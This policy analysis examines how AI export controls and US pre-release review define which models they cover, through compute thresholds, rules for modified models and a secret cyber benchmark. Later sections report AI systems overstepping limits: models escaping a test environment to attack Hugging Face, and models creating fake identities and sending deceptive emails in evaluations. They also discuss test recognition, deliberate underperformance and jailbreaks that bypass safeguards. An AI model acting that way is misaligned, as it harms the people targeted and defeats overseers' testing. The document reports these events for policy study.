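Neither Article 52 nor SB 53 would stop the developer from sending any of the three checkpoints abroad, and the 2024 proposal would not have either. But advance notice could make an export control possible. If US officials learned in April that a large run would start in September, they would have months to write an entry or a letter.

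California has ordered a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027. AGORA's text requires the state's Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute thresholds do reasonably well on the first two points but worse on verification, since usually only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider can see how much compute was used.

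### When a changed model is still the same item

Whether a rule still applies to a modified model can depend on whether it counts as the same model. Nobody needs to settle that question for a rebuilt lathe, because someone can measure the lathe again.

US and EU texts make opposite assumptions about whether a modified model is a new one. In a note to its definition of technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that "the modification of the design of an existing item creates a new item". Read literally, this could make a new item of every fine-tuned copy, meaning one trained further on a smaller set of data, usually for a particular purpose. The European Commission instead treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of "the same model". This would include fine-tuning and quantising, which means storing the model's numbers less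 precisely to save memory.

The EU approach would suit an export control better, since one decision would then apply to all of a model's checkpoints and updates, but it could also leave a developer needing licenses for many harmless variants. BIS's definition of "specially designed" contains a possible compromise. Under it, a product already in production stays in production if its maker only improves its reliability, but a new version that changes "the basic performance or capability" counts as back in development. Applying this rule to an AI model would require measuring the change in capability.

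Under a separate Commission test, an outside company that modifies a model becomes responsible for the new version, as its provider, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the model in the example, the limit is 10^26 operations, so a company could use 9 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming the provider. If the company doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the limit in the example.

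The one-third compute limit is probably too generous. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which institutions quickly changed the abilities of open-weight models with modest data and far less computing than the limit. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the limit and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

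An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set a fixed threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered any version of a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the computing used for the model in the example. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits many of its stricter requirements. SB 53 leaves large developers to set their own criteria for when they have modified a model enough to require new disclosures.

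These tests determine who is responsible for a modified model, but an export official would need to know whether the modified copy still requires a license. If a small change ended the control, an exporter could fine-tune the weights for an afternoon and then ship them without a license. A rule based on total training compute avoids this problem, because fine-tuning only adds to the total.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is harder to deal with. When the European Commission calculates a student's training compute, it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. It does count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, including those the developer discards, unless the resulting data are public. By this method, a student of the 3 × 10^26 model might need only 5 × 10^25 operations. It could then be exported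 freely under a 10^26 threshold, perhaps with much of the teacher's skill at the task that worried officials.

Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, such as by averaging them. The Commission counts the computing used to train all the weights that go into the merged model. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each would therefore count as one with 1.2 × 10^26 once merged, without further training. Under an export rule that counted the same way, a company could send the two abroad separately and merge them there. Developers tend to merge models that share a common base, so the total would usually rise by less.

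A rule that lists a model by name is less reliable than one based on compute or ability, because the developer can rename the model without changing its weights. BIS could instead identify the model file by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but a single further step of training would change the code.

A drafter could extend such a rule to the named model "and any weights derived from it". This would cover fine-tuned, quantised and merged versions, although an official might struggle to prove where a file came from. It would not clearly cover a distilled student, which can learn from the teacher's answers without inheriting its weights. It also would not cover a successor trained from scratch, and successors can arrive quickly. Anthropic had three new internal models between August and November 2026, so a rule that named the first and took three months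 to write would not have covered the other two.

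## Scope set by training compute: the US model-weight rule of 2025

ECCN 4E091 is the only export control that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has based on training compute. It is the model-weight entry in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also called the AI Diffusion Rule. Under the rule, a company needed a license to send the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 or more operations to any other country. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply.

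BIS cited its general powers under ECRA to keep a control list and require licenses, rather than relying on section 4817 and its process for identifying emerging technologies. ECRA also let BIS issue the rule without asking for comments first, though BIS invited them afterwards.

### Why weights, and why 10^26

BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model for a rival to replace. Developers often publish a model's basic design and supporting code, and a rival can reverse-engineer much of the rest. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards more easily. BIS worried about even a single leak because weights are easy to copy and a terrorist group that obtained them might keep the model's abilities permanently.

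BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It pointed to research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), the amount of training data and the compute. But it described a consensus only that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers keep changing their architectures and methods, so the proxy was weakest for comparing models from different years. BIS said it would consider better measures if any appeared.

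BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because it thought it was too late to control smaller models. Companies already stored the weights of those models around the world, and foreign developers offered models of the same class. BIS described models trained with 10^26 operations as "the next generation", and government experts agreed that they would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. BIS published no test results tying 10^26 to a particular ability, such as helping to design a pathogen. The threshold was a forecast about models that BIS regarded as still to come and could hardly have tested.

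BIS also wanted the strongest weights to spread in stages, so that officials and developers would have time to study each generation of models and work on safety measures before the weights were stored widely.

### Counting the operations

The notes to 4E091 include a worked example of how to count. It uses a very simple model, a single layer in which every input connects to every output, with N parameters in total. To process one piece of training data, the model multiplies and adds once for each parameter. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set of D pieces costs:

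C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^26, so the rule would have just covered it. The rule would not have covered the same model trained on 16 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should be the number used per token. A trillion-parameter model that uses a tenth of its parameters for each token would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

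Developers usually apply the formula to pretraining, so it can leave out reinforcement learning. BIS's definition of operations is broader and includes "any subsequent training", but it excludes collecting and curating data. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates many attempts at each task, and BIS's example does not address the compute used to generate them.

Whether the compute used to generate reinforcement learning attempts counts can decide whether a model is covered. For example, a trillion-parameter model that pretrains on 11 trillion tokens uses 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If it then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts in reinforcement learning and trains on all of them, that training adds 3 × 10^25, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25. Generating the attempts requires only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter for each token, and uses another 10^25. If that counts,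 the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the weights need a license. BIS told developers to include "all steps" of the training process, which suggests that it does count, but a developer could have argued otherwise.

If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished synthetic data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants counted as the same model, so a developer could not stay under ten percent by splitting the data generation among them.

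This note largely closes the gap that distillation opens. Under 4E091, a student model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations on the answers of a 3 × 10^26 teacher would have counted as at least 3.5 × 10^26, whereas the European Commission does not count the teacher's training. A developer could still have avoided this by keeping the teacher's share below ten percent, and that share may be enough to pass on a narrow skill.

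The count of training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Many models do better on hard problems if they can work on them for longer, so a company with plenty of chips may get more out of the same weights than their developer did in testing.

### Open weights and a threshold that could only rise

The rule did not cover published weights, in line with the EAR's general exclusion of published technology. BIS also gave reasons specific to AI models. It judged that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Small companies and independent researchers were using open models for work such as translation software and safety research, and BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

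Companies could also train open-weight models further without bringing them under the rule, up to a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure explained below, whichever was higher. If a company took an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, added 3 × 10^25 and kept the result to itself, it would have had a controlled model of 1.1 × 10^26. If it had added only 2.2 × 10^25, the result would have been exempt even though the total was still above 10^26. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the limit as 2 × 10^25, which would have made the second model controlled too, but the binding text of the entry says 2.5 × 10^25.

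BIS saw little point in controlling closed models once anyone could download something just as good. It therefore added a mechanism that could raise the threshold:

1. Officials identify the most advanced open-weight model, using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
2. They estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
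3. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate is exempt, even if it is above 10^26.

If the estimate came to 2 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would no longer need a license. The allowance for further training of open models would rise to 5 × 10^25, a quarter of the estimate. If someone then published a method that halved the compute needed for training, the estimate would stay at 2 × 10^26, because BIS specified that it "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". BIS wanted exporters to be certain that a model they could export without a license would not later need one.

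A company could not make the estimate on its own. It could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. If none of the three had published anything, the company had to ask BIS for a classification.

The mechanism compares training operations, which are only an indirect measure of ability. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. But under the text of the entry, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a license in the example above even if poor training had left it weak, and one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would have been exempt even if unusually efficient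 training had made it the strongest model in the world.

BIS did not say which benchmarks to aggregate, or how. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later built the kind of tool that officials would have needed. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

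score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty will score 50 percent. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

A single scale is convenient for a regulator, but it can hide the capabilities that most concern national security officials. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on one that involved images. An open model with a high overall score could therefore raise the threshold enough to exempt a closed model that was much better at breaking into networks.

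### Where the weights could go

A broad exception, based mainly on where the recipient had its headquarters, made the worldwide license requirement less strict in practice. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation, lists the United States and eighteen other places, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and much of western Europe. A company headquartered in one of them could receive controlled weights without a license at a secure facility anywhere except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

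An American developer could therefore have copied its newest weights to its own data center in Dublin or São Paulo without a license. It would have needed one to send them to a Brazilian company in São Paulo, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The same would have applied to the Brazilian company's Dublin office, because its parent was in Brazil.

The security conditions required windowless server rooms and either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a fifteen-minute response time. The weights had to be stored on machines that no other organisation used. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-secured API. For a trillion-parameter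 model stored at two bytes per parameter, the six-month threshold is about 130 kilobytes a second, which an ordinary home internet connection easily exceeds.

BIS placed no new limits on using a model remotely, because it wanted foreign users to have the benefits of advanced models without holding the weights. A customer in São Paulo could have kept sending questions to the model in Dublin.

The rule also exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed places from the deemed-export requirement, whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a San Francisco laboratory could therefore have worked with the weights without a license. The exemption spared developers a great deal of disruption, but it left protection against theft by insiders largely to the companies.

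### Models trained abroad, and models still in training

4E091 also covered some models that had no American developer. BIS had found that many foreign companies training advanced models, or planning to, used chips made with US technology. It responded with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Such rules usually cover physical goods, such as chips from a foreign factory. BIS applied this one to model weights, treating them as a product of the data centre where they were trained.

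If an Indian developer had trained a model in Mumbai using 2 × 10^26 operations on chips subject to US controls, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to Vietnam, or even to another Indian company. Fine-tuning the model on uncontrolled chips would not have changed this. But the developer would have counted the operations itself, and BIS would have had little way of checking the count from Washington. The rule would not have covered a developer that used only chips outside US jurisdiction, though BIS believed that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips.

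The rule also tried to control models before their weights were finished. In it, BIS warned American cloud companies to be suspicious if a US subsidiary of a company based outside the listed places wanted to rent enough computing power to train a 4E091 model, because the parent might receive the finished weights. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. A cloud company can judge the order by its size, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

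Companies that received advance approval from BIS to build large data centres abroad also needed permission to train a 4E091 model "in whole or in part" outside the listed places. The words "in part" would have extended this condition to the early stages of a large training run, when the model was unfinished and the license requirement did not yet apply.

### How the threshold aged

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years, or roughly 3 × 10^24 by December 2026 (t ≈ 1.9).

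The rate at which training becomes more efficient is uncertain, and older estimates are lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Image recognition in the 2010s may be a poor guide to language models, but the figure is useful as a cautious estimate.

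| Pace of efficiency gains | January 2025 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold a year | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^24 |

Even at the slower pace, by the end of 2026 a developer could have matched the models that worried BIS in January 2025 while staying well under the threshold. LawAI, a legal research group, warned in comments on a California policy report that more efficient training, distillation and heavier use of compute at run time could all leave models that deserve attention below a fixed threshold. It added that a threshold can also keep covering systems that have turned out to be harmless, and that lawmakers tend not to include a way to update the number unless somebody pushes for one. BIS did include an automatic update in 4E091, but it could only raise the threshold.

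BIS could have answered that this decay was tolerable. It expected models behind the frontier to become available from foreign sources and did not want to control such models. By December 2026 the abilities of a strong model from early 2025 were no longer rare, so a rule that stopped covering models with those abilities would have been working as BIS intended. On this view, the threshold only had to cover the newest and strongest models.

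Evidence from Anthropic suggests that it would often have failed to do that too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed under 10^26. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The models of 2026 were also far stronger than those BIS had in mind. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier was rising by about 0.55 points a year on their scale. At that pace it would have risen by a little over one point between January 2025 and December 2026, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

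This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and it does not give a figure for each one. Other developers may have used more compute, in which case the rule would have covered their models but not equally capable ones from Anthropic. Anthropic may also have counted compute differently from BIS. If a Claude model learned heavily from an earlier Claude model's unpublished output, the rule would have added the earlier model's training compute to its total, which might have put some models over 10^26.

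The mechanism for raising the threshold could not have helped, because many of the models the threshold was meant to cover would already have been below it. The mechanism would probably also rarely have been used. A developer that publishes both a model and its training method shows how many operations are enough, so the official estimate could not exceed that number. If open-weight developers also stayed under 10^26 operations, the threshold would not have risen.

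### The case for counting anyway

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer thresholds to the alternatives. BIS noted that a developer sets a "compute budget" at the outset of training, so both the developer and officials could have prepared for a license application months ahead. Competent engineers who multiply 6 by N by D will also get the same answer, whereas testers may disagree about how well a model finds software flaws.

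For future models this is a large advantage, and a cloud provider's records can sometimes confirm the developer's number. But the count is hard to dispute only while it stays simple. BIS's notes made it more complete by including reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but this also gave developers more to dispute, such as whether a teacher model supplied nine or eleven percent of the training, or whether two teachers were variants of one model. The developer holds nearly all the evidence on such questions.

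BIS could also have lowered the threshold. In its press release, BIS said the controls would "initially" apply at 10^26, so officials seem to have expected to revisit the number. To keep up with sixfold gains, they would have had to lower it to about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026, a level reached by training a 100-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. Such a rule would have covered many ordinary commercial models, as well as abilities that foreign developers could by then match, and BIS had already rejected controls of that sort as ineffective.

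A lower threshold would therefore have continued to cover models at a fixed level of ability after that ability was no longer scarce. To adjust the threshold as the frontier moved, officials would have needed to know roughly how much compute the best new models used, a figure that outsiders have tended to overestimate for Anthropic. The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have provided some of this information, but only for planned runs above 10^26.

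### Rescission

The rule was never tested in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that the Commerce Department had begun to rescind it (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

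These objections were mainly about the rule's worldwide system of chip licenses and country tiers. BIS did not argue that 10^26 was the wrong number or that compute was a poor measure of ability, so the rescission is weak evidence about whether a compute threshold can work.

The administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* observed that the concerns behind the old rule remained, since China was reportedly still smuggling chips and trying to develop advanced models. 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. No developer had to defend its count of operations in an enforcement case, and the government never issued an estimate that changed the threshold.

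BIS removed the entry in November 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* describes the removal as formalising the decision of May 2025. The new rule restricts access to advanced chips, including remote access through foreign data centres, but does not replace the control on model weights.

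## Scope set by tested capability: US government review before release

When BIS removed its model-weight entry in November 2026, the US government was already trying another way to identify the models that worry it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, selects models by what they can do in tests, regardless of how much compute their developers used. The order sets up a voluntary review before release and does not require export licenses, but it is relevant to export controls because officials who wanted to license models by ability would need much the same tests. Through the review, the government can also learn about models that nobody outside the developer has seen.

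### Section 3, step by step

The review comes from section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). That section gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days, until August 1, to build a test and design a process that uses it.

Under section 3(a), the agencies must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a scored set of tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in particular programs. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designates these models after consulting other officials. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026),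 a summary by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria are public. Cooley also interprets "maintain" to mean that the agencies will update the benchmark as frontier models advance.

Section 3(b) describes the voluntary part. A developer would go through it roughly like this:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model.
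2. Officials assess the model against the benchmark, and the NSA director decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, with the aim of helping them secure critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model to the partners and later, if it wishes, to everyone else.

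The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. An unsigned earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order calls for limits on how the government uses what it receives but does not specify them, so it is unclear whether the NSA could pass a worrying result to the Commerce Department as grounds for an export control. If it could, a developer might hesitate to submit a model.

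Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so agencies cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a license. But section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's powers under ECRA, which it used against Anthropic ten days later. A developer can therefore decline the review without breaking any rule and still receive a letter requiring it to get an export license.

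The process can cover unreleased models, even partly trained ones, but not future models. Section 3(a) mentions only cyber capabilities, although BIS had justified its 2025 rule partly by the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. A model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking could score below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not itself define "covered frontier model". It also warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

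### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government began reviewing models before the agencies had finished the framework. In June 2026, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

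The preview began on June 26 with about twenty companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, uses milder wording, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI chose the customers and sent officials a list. Altman's memo describes officials making the decisions, and government records that became public in October support it.

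Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The order gives that center no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) had noted two weeks earlier, so officials seem to have been improvising.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. It had agreed to the limits as a short-term step because it thought they were the surest route to a broad release, but it objected to making the process permanent. Its main complaint was that a closed preview keeps the best tools from network defenders and others. Google also gave the government early access that month to a cybersecurity model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*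 (Forlini, 2026).

### A framework outsiders cannot read

On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other companies at the White House. The officials did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended these meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. "State of the art" depends on how a model ranks against others, so a model can lose that status when a competitor releases a better one, without its own capabilities changing. The NSA may also know of stronger unreleased models at other companies, so a developer might be unable to work out its model's rank even if it knew the definition.

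During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials asked companies to submit models that are close to launch. This timing makes sense for testing safeguards, which developers may still be changing in the last weeks, but it leaves out most of the time a company spends using a model internally. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals often left out this internal use altogether.

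In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode back to early May, when AI agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A government review that starts a month before launch could easily come too late to catch behavior like this.

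The framework also excludes open-weight models, and reportedly specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell reports that officials told companies they might include open models later. The exclusion is awkward because a check before release is more useful for a model that its developer cannot switch off afterwards. Including open models would still not address Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who explained that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to care about.

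*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to provide an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index. One record is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories, dated June 25 to September 17, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials took these names from customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

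The earliest of these messages dates from the day before OpenAI's preview. The index omits the laboratories' names, but it is good evidence that officials cleared individual customers, as Altman had told his staff. It also suggests that the practice continued well after the GPT-5.6 preview.

The framework was still secret in early November. The Trump administration had refused to release it despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The reviews continued. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, it gave the model first to a group of cyber defenders and said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, announced the general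 release on November 10, thirteen days after the limited release, the same interval as for GPT-5.6.

### Ability and safeguards

Testers can measure what a model can do with its guardrails off or what an ordinary user can get from it with them on, and the results may differ greatly. With guardrails off, Carbon scored 54.8 percent on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, and 71.0 percent on CWE-bench, another security test, according to results Google published. A member of the public who asked Carbon for a working attack would presumably get less.

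OpenAI describes several safeguards against misuse of GPT-5.6. It trained the model to refuse requests for prohibited attacks. Separate programs called classifiers check the answer as the model writes it, and in risky cases they can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI can also look for patterns across a customer's account. To find weaknesses in these safeguards, it spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time on automated attacks. It was looking mainly for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around the safeguards in many situations.

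An export rule should measure a model's capabilities with or without safeguards depending on what leaves the country. Someone who receives the weights can remove the safeguards, so a license for weights should depend on what the model can do without them. A customer abroad who uses the model over a network gets the version with safeguards, until someone finds a jailbreak. Section 3(a) refers only to a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not specify which version the NSA should test.

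Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how unstable a measurement taken with safeguards on can be. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. A test with safeguards on could have rated Fable 5 much safer than Mythos 5, but that rating would have been out of date once researchers bypassed the safeguards, even though the weights had become no more capable.

### What testers can learn in 30 days

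Officials can use test results to compare a new model with models they already worry about. On another security benchmark, ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, performed about as well as an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, while writing only about a third as much text. Before release, an official could learn from this result, but not from the amount of training compute, that a second company had matched a model Anthropic had offered only to selected partners, and could do so at lower cost.

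A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the code of the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own "under the conditions tested". OpenAI concluded that the model was below "Cyber Critical", a danger level in its safety policy, but cautioned that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

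One of those conditions is how much computing the testers pay for. The GPT-5.6 models did better on ExploitGym when OpenAI let them reason for longer, so a single model can fall on either side of a threshold depending on the budget. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model completes a certain attack in 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that testers see no success in n attempts is:

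P(no success) = 0.99^n

If a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, testers who make 50 attempts have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no successes, so they would more likely than not report that the model could not carry out the attack. A criminal group that could afford 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 failures in a row, and that result covers only one attack on one target with one style of instruction. A usable threshold therefore has to include a budget as well as a score. Whether the NSA's threshold includes a budget is classified.

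A benchmark that measures a model's skill can also fail to show how the model will use it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, Nolan reports. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The 19 actions also came from a few connected behaviours. But the researchers had not set out to test for unauthorized actions and could not fully explain them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in the same month.

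Some models can recognise a test, which makes evidence about their skill and behaviour less reliable. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published by the UK institute in October, replayed the July scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. It is hard to know how much of the improvement would remain in a situation the models believed was real.

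A model might deliberately do badly on a capability benchmark. Keeping the tasks secret helps a little, since it keeps them out of the training data and prevents developers from practising on them. But the model may still recognise a test from unrealistic details, such as a company network with only three computers and no employees.

Thirty days is enough to run a fixed set of tasks many times, but it gives testers much less chance to find the clever instruction or extra tool that outsiders may discover once thousands of people use the model. The people who got around Fable 5's safeguards took only days, but they had a released product and presumably many more people than a government team would have.

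### Planning around a secret threshold

Under the 2025 rule, a developer could estimate before training whether its model would need a license. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer planning a model doesn't know what score the model will get or what score would bring it within the order's scope. The developer can ask officials during development, and section 3(a) lets agencies share their assessments "as appropriate". But because officials prefer to assess nearly finished models, a firm answer is likely to come after the developer has spent most of the money.

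Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm note, advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. This is a minor burden for a company that releases one major model a year. But Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after the previous model in the series, so two full 30-day reviews would have overlapped.

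A large developer can make a reasonable guess at the threshold by running public benchmarks such as ExploitGym, comparing its new model with those officials have already reviewed, and asking the staff who worked on those reviews. A newcomer has much less information. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. According to Nolan, some companies that work with open weights also fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

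There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government worries about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts this but told Mitchell that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works." That distinction seems right, since officials could publish the steps, the deadlines and the decision-maker's name without revealing any tasks. Defenders of the secrecy also argue that the framework is still changing, but this is less convincing because governments often change published regulations.

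Keeping the test secret would cause more trouble in an export rule than in a voluntary review. Exporters classify their own products, and a developer cannot classify its model against a test it is not allowed to see. The government could avoid this by requiring a license only after the NSA notifies the developer of its decision. But developers could then export any model without a license until officials had tested it, so the control would depend on developers submitting their models before exporting the weights.

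### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Critics on both the left and the right argue that the review is a licensing system under another name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, described it that way on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Its main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and that even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with a broad release.

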